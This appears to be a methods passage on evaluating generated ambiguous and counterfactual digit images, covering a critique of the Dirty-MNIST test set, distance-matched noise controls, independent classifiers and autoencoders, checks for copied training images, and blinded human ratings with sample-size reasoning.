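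For digits, a test set called Dirty-MNIST combines ordinary digits, the ambiguous digits from Mukhoti and colleagues, and clothing. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes it as the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty. But Weiss and colleagues report that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous digits have unambiguous labels. They also object that its creators selected the images using classifier-based scores, which makes it partly circular as a test of such scores. Digits that people have labelled as ambiguous would be a better choice.

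A noise control needs to change the image by as much as the edit does. If a counterfactual is a distance of 5 from its original in pixel space, the control could be the original plus random noise that also moves it by 5. Feinman and colleagues used this kind of comparison. If the noisy original and the counterfactual get similar scores, the scores may be measuring how much the image changed instead of how well it shows the target class.

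A search can raise its own classifier's confidence without making the images more realistic. Checking the images with a second classifier that played no part in generating them helps guard against this. The second classifier should have a different random start and preferably a different design. Another type of model, such as an autoencoder, can also help, but it needs to be tested separately. After training on digits, the autoencoder used by Weiss and colleagues detected clothing as unfamiliar almost perfectly. After training on clothing, it did no better than chance at detecting digits, probably because it could also reconstruct their simpler shapes.

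To check for copying, researchers can measure how far each generated image is from its nearest training image, in pixels or in the latent space, and flag those that are closer than almost all held-out images. They can then show each flagged image beside its nearest training image and the original it was supposed to alter.

Of these controls, only human ratings measure realism directly. Weiss and colleagues write that their ambiguous digits still need a comprehensive human study. Raters should see the images one at a time, mixed with control images, without knowing where each came from. They should say which digit they see and, separately, whether they think a person wrote it.

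For each generation method, the raters should see equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of mean and distance where possible, since a random sample might contain few images on which the two scores disagree. If people judged 90 of 100 images in one group and 80 of 100 in another to be handwritten, the difference of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of about 5 points. Detecting a smaller difference would require more images.
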